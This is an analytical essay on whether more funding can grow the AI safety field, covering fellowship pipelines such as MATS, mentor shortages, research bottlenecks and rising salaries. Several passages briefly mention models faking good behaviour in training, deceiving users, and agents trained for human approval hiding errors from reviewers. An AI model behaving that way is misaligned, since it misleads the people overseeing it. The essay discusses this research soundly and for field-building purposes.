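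BlueDot Impact's introductory courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours, so a newcomer can finish one in an intensive week. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, it trained 3,500 people in 2024, and it has now trained more than 10,000 in total. BlueDot has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year, so introductory training has no obvious shortage of money.

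BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of the 10,000 people who have taken its courses would be 2,500, but the whole AI safety field has only about 1,400 people, so BlueDot must define such roles broadly. Some graduates went into biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches, and some of the 10,000 presumably never finished a course.

The next step is a fellowship, in which a newcomer spends about three months on a research project under an experienced mentor. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete a fellowship in 2026 and found that many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Most programs are small. GovAI's fellowship in AI governance had a record 74 participants, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

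MATS, one of the largest programs, started with a cohort of five. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 applications for winter 2024–25 and 2,210 for summer 2026. About 600 of the summer applicants reached the last stage, and about 120, or 5% of all applicants, got offers. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that applicants practically need some finished research to have a chance. Many of them must therefore have already spent months on their own projects.

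Even successful applicants take a long time to finish training. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 cohort were due on September 6, and the program starts on January 19. It lasts 10 to 12 weeks, after which fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply for the extension. A fellow who takes it finishes 13 to 20 months after first applying to the program. If a donor paid in spring 2027 for an extra place, the field might not gain a trained researcher until the second half of 2028.

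Three-quarters of the people who completed MATS before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. MATS previously reported 80% for people who finished before 2025. The drop may only mean that the newest alumni are still looking for work. MATS found that 61% of fellows who took the extension in 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and 17% had no job. If the summer 2026 cohort does as well as earlier ones, about 90 of its 2,210 applicants will end up working in the field through it.

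Other fellowships probably place a smaller share of their fellows. If 75% of this year's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows found work in AI safety, they would add 1,500 to 1,900 people to a field of 1,400. The total also counts some fellows more than once. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship.

Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes a fellow to become a team leader, but some have done it quickly. Joseph Bloom was a MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 and was leading a research team within three years. Marius Hobbhahn, another alumnus, runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and has returned to MATS as a mentor. These are among the program's best-known successes, so the typical fellow presumably takes longer or never leads a team.

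### Why mentors limit growth

MATS interviewed employers and found a shortage of supervisors. Money alone doesn't fix this, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. The employers wanted recruits who could choose their own research questions and work almost unsupervised, which few people can do straight after a three-month fellowship.

Fellowship mentors have been easier to find. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, and about 120 fellows and 100 mentors by summer 2026, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from about three to just over one. Some mentors share a group of fellows, and many work at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Persuading someone to mentor a fellow for 12 weeks is much easier than finding a research lead who will manage that person for years, so fellowships can grow faster than the jobs they are meant to lead to.

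A small model shows how a shortage of supervisors slows growth. Suppose the field starts with 100 mentors who each train four people a year. One trainee in eight becomes a mentor three years later, and no mentors leave. Each mentor then produces half a new mentor a year, after the delay, so the number of mentors is

*M*(*t*) = *M*(*t* − 1) + 0.5 × *M*(*t* − 3).

The field trains 400 people in each of the first three years, then 600, 800 and 1,000. After that, growth settles at about 30% a year. The table compares this with four ways extra money might help.

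| What the money changes | Trained in year 1 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Six-year total | Mentors in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 3,600 | 250 |
| Each mentor takes eight people, but only one in 16 becomes a mentor | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 7,200 | 250 |
| 50 experienced people join as mentors in year 1 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 5,400 | 375 |
| One trainee in four becomes a mentor | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 4,800 | 400 |
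| Trainees become mentors after two years | 400 | 800 | 1,500 | 4,800 | 375 |

If donors only pay for more training places, the number of trainees doubles, but the field has no more mentors in year 6 than it would have had anyway. Recruiting experienced people from outside the field helps immediately. Turning more trainees into mentors, perhaps by funding longer fellowships and first jobs, has no effect for three years but produces the most mentors by year 6.

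The one-in-eight rate is an assumption. The nearest actual figure is that about 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have co-founded a start-up in AI safety or security. MATS had trained 446 people by the end of 2025, so if one in eight became mentors, there would be 56 of them. At least 44 of MATS's 100 mentors would then have come from elsewhere, which suggests that outside recruitment already matters a great deal.

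BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* sets a target of 100,000 people working on AI safety by 2030, up from about 2,000. At the model's growth rate of 30% a year, that would take 15 years. MATS doesn't yet know how fast it should grow. In September it advertised for an analyst whose work would include estimating the value of one more fellow or mentor. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), said that MATS's understanding of its own impact was still too qualitative.

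AI agents could ease the shortage of supervisors by doing some of the work that juniors do now. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools. But if an organization stops hiring juniors, it will no longer be training its next research leads.

### Which other roles are short

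Besides research leads, the field is short of research managers and heads of operations. Zurek reviewed about three years of the field's publications on hiring and found that research managers, who support researchers and keep projects on course, were particularly hard to find. They don't have to be excellent researchers, so some people who now compete for research posts might do more good as managers. Organizations also struggle to find a head of operations, and without one they may be unable to hire several more researchers. Candidates tend to be either junior people committed to AI safety or experienced managers with little interest in it.

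The training programs do little to correct this. Only about seven of them prepare people for roles outside research, and those will produce around 300 fellows this year. People who run such programs say that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five qualified ones. They published this comparison while recruiting for a new generalist program, and they counted only people with strong commitment and a good knowledge of AI safety as qualified. One reader of Zurek's review, responding to a similar claim about field-builders, pointed out that environmental, labor and religious movements employ tens of thousands of experienced organizers. Some of the shortage may therefore result from where employers look for candidates.

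In policy, MATS's interviewees mostly wanted people who had worked in government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know how agencies make rules or how Congress differs from the executive branch, and they can't learn much of this from reading.

The evidence on founders is poor. Zurek found only anecdotes and guessed that people start a few tens of AI safety organizations a year, many of which don't last. Hazell thinks that founding and scaling very ambitious organizations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's fund for effective giving and careers, which covers more than AI safety, has nearly three times as much money this year. Coefficient Giving says the supply of founders is one of the limits it might hit if funding stayed that high. It also says there are few credible incubators to help people start organizations.

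A large surge would likely run into a shortage of founders. Growing the field to 7,500 people in three years through new ten-person organizations, as in the earlier example, would take about 200 new organizations a year. If MATS trained 360 people a year and 10% became co-founders, working in pairs, they would start 18 organizations a year.

Existing groups can take some of the new people. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The money also covers a new governance team, more events and at least 20 fellows a year. Reaching 7,500 people would still require about 135 organizations to each add 15 people a year for three years.

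Zurek suggests that the field gives people little reason to become founders. Leading an organization brings more risk than research but not much more status. Incubators and funders want credibility, which people usually earn through research fellowships, so someone who would make a good chief executive but a mediocre researcher may never earn it. MATS now has a track for founders and field-builders, but it is too new to have much of a record.

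### Why good applicants still can't find jobs

Many people who want to work in AI safety would be surprised to hear that the field is short of talent. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews, reports that one organization received 670 applications for a single job. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance immediately. Yet jobs stayed open for months, and one senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team.

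Eighteen of the 25 people interviewed were trying to enter the field, and most of them had come forward after reading an earlier article on the subject. People who had found jobs easily had less reason to respond. The number of applications is also weak evidence, because AI tools have made applying so easy. Semafor's *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants* (2026) reported that the payroll company Deel received 1.3 million applications last year and hired 2,900 people, or about 0.2%. The 20 promising candidates per round are stronger evidence, although some employers said that people with impressive résumés did badly when given real work.

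A shortage of supervisors can leave candidates complaining that there are no jobs while organizations complain that they are short of talent. Suppose an organization has time to supervise one more person and 20 good candidates apply. It hires one, and the other 19 conclude that there are no jobs. The organization still says it is short of talent, because it needs someone who could manage those 19.

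Employers also find it hard to tell which applicants are good. When MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings, the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped decide who got in but didn't predict mentors' ratings in any of three cohorts. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, which makes the applications look less useful than they are. But with about 18 applicants per place, MATS is probably rejecting many people who would have done just as well.

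Employers therefore rely on recommendations from people they trust, and a fellowship is one way to earn such a recommendation. Of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 MATS survey, 32 said the program had improved their research skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, and 21 that they had benefited from a mentor's reference. To the extent that fellowships only certify people who were already good, funding more fellowships changes who gets the jobs without adding jobs.

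Money could help with hiring and supervision. Some employers suggested four-week paid trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates as a fellowship does. They could also hire managers from other fields to take routine supervision off senior researchers. Before paying for either, a funder could ask an organization why it didn't hire its second-best candidate. If the reason was the budget, a grant would solve the problem directly. But MATS's interviewers found a few large organizations that had room for more people and couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits, which a donor can do little about.

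### AI companies as rivals and as a source of people

Non-profits compete with AI companies for many of the same people. More than 200 MATS alumni work at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as the non-profits METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised several roles on Google DeepMind's safety team, mainly in San Francisco and London, where many safety non-profits also recruit. AI companies usually pay more, and some safety work is only possible inside them.

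A researcher who joins a company's safety team still works on safety, but a donor can no longer pay for that person's time. The field loses more when someone moves to making AI more capable. In 2024, three alumni told MATS that they were doing such work, including two at Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. By a rough count, about 4.5% of people who had completed various fellowships were at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Most of the competition for researchers is therefore over where they do safety work.

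Researchers also leave AI companies to found or join safety organizations. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who also worked at OpenAI, founded METR. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK government's AI Security Institute and later leading Resolution.

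All four left those companies before Anthropic went public, so their departures are not evidence that sudden wealth makes people leave. It is too early to look for that effect at Anthropic, where many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027. Once they can, some will be able to work for a non-profit salary, or no salary, and pay for a new organization's first year themselves. Others may retire, or stay because they think they can do more good inside the company.

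Even 30 people leaving could matter. If each built a team of ten, they would create 300 jobs, about as many as the field would add in a year at its recent 21% growth rate. They would also be the experienced outsiders who help most quickly in the mentor model. But the people best prepared to lead a safety team often already lead one at Anthropic or supervise MATS fellows, so the field would gain fewer than 30 new leaders.

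## Research ideas and work that cannot be sped up with money

Research leads also need worthwhile projects to lead. People who say that AI safety is short of ideas may mean that it has too few promising research directions, that researchers can't agree on which directions are promising, or that some of the work has to happen in order, so extra staff won't speed it up. A funder could deal with disagreement by backing several rival approaches at once, but that wouldn't shorten a sequence of steps that takes ten years.

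### Do calls for proposals run out of good ideas?

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving (CG), invited applications in 21 areas of technical safety research through its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. It asked for only 300 words at first and told people to apply even if they might turn the money down, because the call was partly an experiment to measure demand.

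CG doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or what share it funded. Its technical safety grants that year totaled $157 million, nearly four times the amount planned for the call, so it can't have been badly short of projects, though some of that money went to groups that hadn't applied through the call.

The 21 areas are a poor guide to how many research directions exist, because Open Philanthropy, as it acknowledged, favored subjects its evaluators already knew. It marked eight topics as favorites, including experiments on whether models fake good behavior during training. It set a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Yet it was far from confident that any existing technique would still work on AI far beyond human ability. The call therefore covered many ways to study current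 models but discouraged most proposals for new ways to align superintelligence.

Better figures exist for the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute runs with other governments, companies and charities. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding, about 7.5% of all applications but 59% of the shortlist.

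The institute hasn't said whether good proposals went unfunded, but its figures are enough for a rough estimate. The fund grew from just over £15 million at launch to £27 million by the time it announced the grants, or an average of £450,000 per project. At that average, the original money would have paid for about 33 projects, so the new partners' money probably funded some good proposals that would otherwise have been rejected. If all 41 rejected finalists deserved funding, along with a tenth of the 700 or so applicants who never reached the shortlist, they would have needed another £50 million (roughly $65 million) at the same average cost. That is only about 4% of the $1.6 billion that philanthropists already spend on the field each year.

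This estimate could be far too low for a larger fund, because no grant could exceed £1 million, so nobody with a £20 million idea had a reason to apply. The round also reached people outside the usual AI safety groups. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris won funding to study rules and incentives for AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a way to make the results of AI training more predictable. The Future Fund's 2022 competition mostly produced ideas its staff already knew, so approaching other disciplines directly may work better than asking everyone for ideas.

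The AI Security Institute planned a second funding round for summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program this year as unlikely, without giving a reason. Members of the team that ran the fund had left to start the alignment research organization Resolution, so a lack of staff is a more likely explanation than a lack of applicants.

People close to AI safety funding also report plenty of work to do. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in October 2025 that AI safety had changed from a field of frustrating theory into one with many well-defined projects ready to start, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Both were encouraging readers to join the field, but their accounts fit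 the Alignment Project's figures. For work on current models, the field seems to run short of people before ideas.

### When researchers disagree about what would work

Karnofsky's many projects are worth funding only if modest safeguards together provide substantial protection. Some researchers think they don't, and that current alignment research would fail to prevent a disaster on any budget. They expect methods developed on today's models to stop working when AI becomes much more capable than the people checking it.

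Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, takes a position between these two. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies mostly combine training a model to have good character, using models to help supervise models, and close monitoring. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will. He gave the example of Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. When his interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalize better, Irving agreed that they might but thought companies were relying on this too heavily.

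A simple model shows how much this disagreement affects the field's absorptive capacity. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and each safeguard program costs $100 million a year and removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A funder keeps adding programs until the next one would reduce the risk by less than half a percentage point. The first program cuts the risk by 2 points, the second by 1.8, and the fourteenth and last by just over 0.5. If there is some chance that all the safeguards would fail together, each program reduces the risk by less.

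| Chance that all safeguards fail together | Risk removed by the first program | Amount the funder would spend per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points | $1.4 billion |
| 50% | 1 point | $700 million |
| 80% | 0.4 points | Nothing |

The people, proposals and prices are the same in every row. A funder who believes the bottom row might give the whole budget to advocacy for slowing AI development and still agree with Karnofsky that there are plenty of projects.

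Safeguards could well fail together. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that separate pieces of alignment research often share assumptions and methods, so ten reassuring results may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. They worry that researchers will combine such results into an overconfident judgment that a model is safe, even if each result is correct.

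Disagreement can also be a reason to spend more. Resolution says it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, and plans to pursue many at once. If 20 approaches each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 64%. The chance would be lower if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, so the approaches need to differ. Resolution thinks safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

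Funders still have to tell a serious unusual proposal from a weak one. One critic doubted that most of CG's grantmakers understood the hardest alignment problems, and guessed in a reply to *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that hiring one who did could roughly double the amount of very well-directed money. If the critic is right, funders may reject unfamiliar ideas along with bad ones, and the field will look short of ideas to outsiders.

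CG has since made a large grant for theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. Some of Resolution's work would have fitted the 2025 call, so the grant doesn't completely reverse CG's earlier priorities, but it is four times what CG had planned to spend on all 21 areas together.

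### Work that has to happen in order

Some alignment researchers have long argued that the field's scarcest resource is time. In one hypothetical example they give, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, because every step within a piece depends on the one before. The whole project would therefore take at least 25 years, however many people the field hired.

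At $400,000 per person-year, the whole program would cost $400 million. A more pessimistic version assumes that only a tenth of the people hired for the parallel part do the job properly, and that they do so only half the time. That part would then take 1,800 people ten years and cost $720 million a year, still less than half of what the field spends now. On these invented numbers, the field could already afford all the research and would fail only because it had started too late.

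The argument is strongest for theory. Many people can study the behavior of current models in parallel, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds may take one person years of concentrated work. In mathematics and physics, a misleading way of framing a problem has sometimes persisted until a new generation replaced it. Supporters add that leading alignment researchers tend to follow separate paths and rarely speed each other up. Good assistants might make one of these researchers twice as fast. Hiring more such researchers improves the odds that one of them is on a short path, but even a short path takes some minimum time.

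A related problem in software is Brooks's law. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Doubling a team from 40 to 80 people raises the number of pairs of colleagues from 780 to 3,160. Resolution, which hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, plans to limit this problem by giving a handful of research directors their own teams and substantial autonomy. Brooks's law applies to people joining the same project, so two independent groups working on different problems don't slow each other down unless they compete for the same senior staff.

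Few research programs are entirely sequential. Suppose one would take today's staff ten years, with 40% of the work strictly sequential and the rest easy to divide. With *n* times the staff, and ignoring the costs Brooks described, it would take 4 + 6/*n* years. Doubling the staff would cut the time to seven years, and ten times the staff would cut it to 4.6. If dangerous AI were five years away, six times the staff would finish just in time. No amount of hiring could cut the time below four years, so the program would finish too late if dangerous AI were three years away.

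Money can speed up some research that has to happen in sequence, even without adding people. If groups in separate organizations exchange ideas every six months, they do so only six times in three years. Resolution wants its researchers in one building partly so that an advance in one area reaches the others much sooner.

### How far AI agents can shorten the sequence

AI agents might speed up even the research steps that must happen one after another. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents tried to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring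 method also outperformed the original model on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the number of attempts also matters. The agents averaged about 30 rounds each in at most two days, and a person running one experiment every working day would need six weeks to do as many.

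Chen and colleagues found that the agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their methods stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the agents didn't need a growing supply of new ideas to improve. Starting them from a human researcher's idea didn't help.

Resolution cites a more dramatic result from mathematics, where frontier models disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. People had failed to settle it for about 80 years, so slow human progress on a problem doesn't prove that it needs many more years of sequential work.

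Both cases had a clear measure of success, either a benchmark score or a valid proof. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment also depends on tasks that have no such measure and where human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about a more powerful one. Agents trained to win human approval would tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a developer that mistakenly judges a dangerous model safe could release it before anyone finds the error. Irving and one of his three coauthors later helped found Resolution, which is investing heavily in automated research, so they evidently consider the problem serious but not hopeless. Resolution also thinks that today's models are worse than the best human researchers at choosing which theorems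 to prove and which experiments to run.

Agents may therefore shorten only part of the sequence. In the ten-year program, suppose they do half of the sequential work ten times faster and can't help with the rest. The minimum duration would fall from four years to 2.2, and with ten times the staff the program would take 2.8 years. A donor could then meet a three-year deadline, which no budget could have met before, by paying for about 7.5 times the staff or for agents that do the same work. Human judgment would still take two of the 2.2 years, so researchers would have to start that work almost immediately, before most of the new money arrives.

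## Higher salaries and larger grants for the same work

Donors who want AI safety work to start at once will hire from a workforce that can't grow much in a year, so they may mostly bid up its pay. How much pay rises depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of workers grows when pay rises by 1%. A 10% raise brings in about 20% more workers if the elasticity is 2, but only about 1% more if it is 0.1.

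Suppose budgets double but the number of people rises by only 30%. The average cost per person then rises by 54% (2/1.3 ≈ 1.54), which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. More generally, if salaries take up the whole budget and the elasticity is ε, multiplying the budget by *B* multiplies the number of people by *B*^(ε/(1+ε)) and their pay by *B*^(1/(1+ε)). The table applies these formulas to a doubling and to the high estimate of new money, in which funding grows 4.5-fold, from $1.6 billion to $7.2 billion a year.

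| Elasticity | People, if budgets double | Pay, if budgets double | People, if budgets grow 4.5-fold | Pay, if budgets grow 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | +9% | +84% | +20% | +274% |
| 0.6 | +30% | +54% | +76% | +156% |
| 2 | +59% | +26% | +173% | +65% |

Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) found in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* that when the average stock-market value of patents in a research field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14%. Inventors receive only part of a patent's value, so they may respond more strongly to pay itself. The AI safety field is also tiny compared with the machine-learning industry, and a few hundred recruits from that industry would enlarge the field greatly.

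The supply of workers probably responds to pay much more in some roles than in others. Junior research posts already attract plenty of applicants at current salaries, so a funding surge would mostly raise the pay of research leads, who are much scarcer.

Raising pay to attract newcomers is expensive because existing staff usually want the raise too. At an elasticity of 0.6, a field of 1,400 people on $400,000 each would have to raise pay by 17% to recruit another 140. Payroll would rise from $560 million to $722 million, so each recruit would in effect cost donors almost $1.2 million a year.

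### When the US government spent more on research

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US wage data and found that government research funding raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Salaries make up most research spending, so conventional estimates of how much research the funding produced, which ignore this rise in pay, might be 30% to 50% too high.

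Government money also raised wages at firms that received none of it, so they could afford less research. Something similar could happen to METR, which accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. If Anthropic's founders paid for large raises at other safety groups, METR would have to match those raises with money from a smaller set of donors.

Goolsbee's estimate probably overstates how much donors could raise the pay of machine-learning researchers in general, because AI companies employ far more of them than safety non-profits do. It is more relevant to the few people with years of experience in AI safety, since donors fund a large share of the jobs that use that experience.

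The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, provides a test closer in scale to the expected surge. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 and then stopped growing. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) tracks the NIH's standard grants, which each pay for one senior scientist's team. The table shows the paper's figures for new projects, not adjusted for inflation.

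| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average award | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

Between 1997 and 2003, the number of awards rose by 30% and the average award by 59%. Most of the increase in award size paid for more research per award rather than a higher price for the same work, even though the figures are close to the 30% and 54% in the earlier example. US consumer prices rose by about 15%. The NIH budget grew by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and by 66% after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research, so research became only about 6% more expensive relative to consumer prices. After both adjustments, the average award bought about 30% more research.

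Much of the money was spent on postdocs, researchers in temporary posts after a PhD. Their numbers grew quickly while the number of lab heads barely changed. Much of the increase came from foreign-born researchers, about half of whom had trained outside the US. This supply of people from abroad probably helped keep research costs down.

Even so, Freeman and Van Reenen found it hard to show that the doubling raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from US labs kept growing at a steady rate. They also cite a study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one and found that the grant had only a small effect on publications. Neither result shows what would have happened without the doubling, and paper counts don't measure quality. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied postwar changes in US research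 budgets and found that more non-defense funding raised innovation and productivity in the long run. Those gains would come too late for a donor who expects dangerous AI within five years.

Growth in the NIH budget slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, then stopped, so inflation reduced what the budget could buy. By 2006 the NIH was making 20% fewer new awards than in 2003. Researchers responded to the worse odds by applying more often, which gave reviewers more work, and the success rate fell by a third. People who had become postdocs during the boom faced more competition for about the same number of permanent jobs.

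Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that a gradual increase would have been better, because disruption grows faster than the size of the change. If disruption grows with the square of the number of people hired in a year, hiring 1,000 people in one year is five times as disruptive as hiring 200 a year for five years.

AI safety resembles biomedicine in having one dominant funder and senior researchers who supervise juniors. But it doesn't have a large supply of research leads abroad, and its existing leads can often get jobs at AI companies. Its costs will probably rise by more than 6%, especially if budgets quadruple. AI safety donors have the advantage that they can promise money for several years and set it aside in advance, whereas the NIH depends on Congress for a new budget each year.

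### Pay at safety non-profits and AI companies

Some safety non-profits now advertise salaries close to those at AI companies. The table compares research jobs open in 2026. Its sources are 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*, Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* and a job listing from METR (2026). Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

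| Employer | Type | Advertised salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | $350,000–850,000 | $600,000 |
| METR | Non-profit | $286,000–503,000 | $394,000 |
| Transluce | Non-profit | $250,000–500,000 | $375,000 |
| Anthropic | Company | $350,000–500,000, plus shares | $425,000 |
| OpenAI | Company | $295,000–500,000, plus shares and bonuses | $398,000 |

Anthropic's value roughly tripled between March and November 2026, so shares it granted early in the year could now be worth far more than the salary paid alongside them. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough estimates of $1 million a year for most researchers at leading companies and over $30 million for a few stars. The midpoint of METR's pay range is about 40% of the $1 million figure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports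 that EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, has lost staff to companies that tripled or quadrupled their pay.

METR's salaries have risen quickly. An advertisement online by May 2024 offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. The midpoint has since risen by 31%, and the bottom of the range by 59%. Anthropic's range seems to have moved much less. Its advertisement *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, online by April 2024, offered $280,000 to $600,000, a range with a slightly higher midpoint than its 2026 one. METR therefore seems to have been catching up with the companies' salaries, and it now promises base pay "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. The old and new posts aren't identical, and nobody outside these organizations knows where in these ranges they hire people.

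Some of the increase reflects the salaries technology companies set for experienced engineers, not a shortage of AI safety researchers. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* role offers $328,000 to $579,000, more than METR's researchers get, and requires at least seven years' experience in security, software or a similar field. Other support roles pay less. Redwood advertised $200,000 to $250,000 for someone to lead its people operations.

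Grant sizes are harder to compare over time. The Future Fund's AI grants in 2022 averaged about $260,000, and first-round grants from the UK government's Alignment Project averaged £450,000 (about $590,000), but the two funders supported different kinds of project. Coefficient Giving's (CG's) $160 million for Resolution comes to $2–4 million for each of the 40 to 80 staff Resolution hopes to have within two years, but the money also covers computing and may have to last well beyond those two years.

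Spending per person is a better guide. If philanthropic spending grows by 60% a year and the technical workforce by 21%, spending per person rises by 1.6/1.21, or about 32% a year. METR's pay midpoint rose by at most about 15% a year. If pay rose that fast everywhere, it would account for about half of the growth in spending per person, with computing, events and other costs making up the rest. Both growth rates are rough, and METR probably isn't typical. Funders could get a much better estimate by comparing spending per staff member, excluding computing, across renewal grants to the same groups.

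### What higher pay can buy

Better pay can also enlarge the field. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues that organizations short of talent should consider raising salaries, because holding wages down generally produces shortages. On this view, research leads and heads of operations are scarce partly because of what non-profits have chosen to pay. *Remuneration in effective altruism* likewise favors substantial pay, arguing that the benefits of stronger incentives would likely outweigh the cost.

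Some employers reply that they already offer more when they think it will secure a particular candidate. If so, a general raise would mostly go to people who would have taken the job anyway. But individual offers don't reach people who saw the advertised salary and never applied, and experienced managers and engineers outside the field are the most likely to do this. The people who respond to a higher advertised salary may include some who come mainly for the money.

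The case for higher salaries is clearer when they help keep senior staff. Suppose a research lead and four juniors cost $2 million a year in total, and the team would lose half its output for a year, worth $1 million at cost, if the lead left. A $200,000 raise pays for itself if it reduces the chance of the lead leaving by 20 percentage points. The same raise would rarely be worth it for a junior whom the group could replace from 20 good applicants.

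Raises that only move researchers between AI companies and non-profits add little to the total amount of safety work. Higher pay expands the field when it attracts people from other industries, such as an engineer at a bank, or persuades someone to take a safety job instead of retiring on their Anthropic shares.

Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001) argues that subsidizing demand for scientists works only if the education system responds by training more of them. In AI safety, a donor who pays for longer fellowships and first jobs increases the supply of researchers, while one who funds ten groups trying to hire the same research lead increases demand.

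### Unequal pay, dependence and cuts

A funding surge won't reach every group at once, and pay is already uneven. *Ryan Kidd's quick takes* collects salaries from the tax filings of AI safety and effective altruism non-profits for 2019 to 2023. The most common salary in 2023 was about $178,000, though the filings leave out many people who earned under $100,000. Organizations of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR.AI, paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles. Kidd suspected this was mainly because some had more funding.

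Funders offer some of the higher salaries in the field. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* listing advertises $220,000 to $300,000, and CG offers up to $319,500. One reader of *Offering higher salaries than social sector peers* noted that funders can pay in ways their grantees can't. In a field this small, a funder that hires the head of a policy group may weaken an organization it supports.

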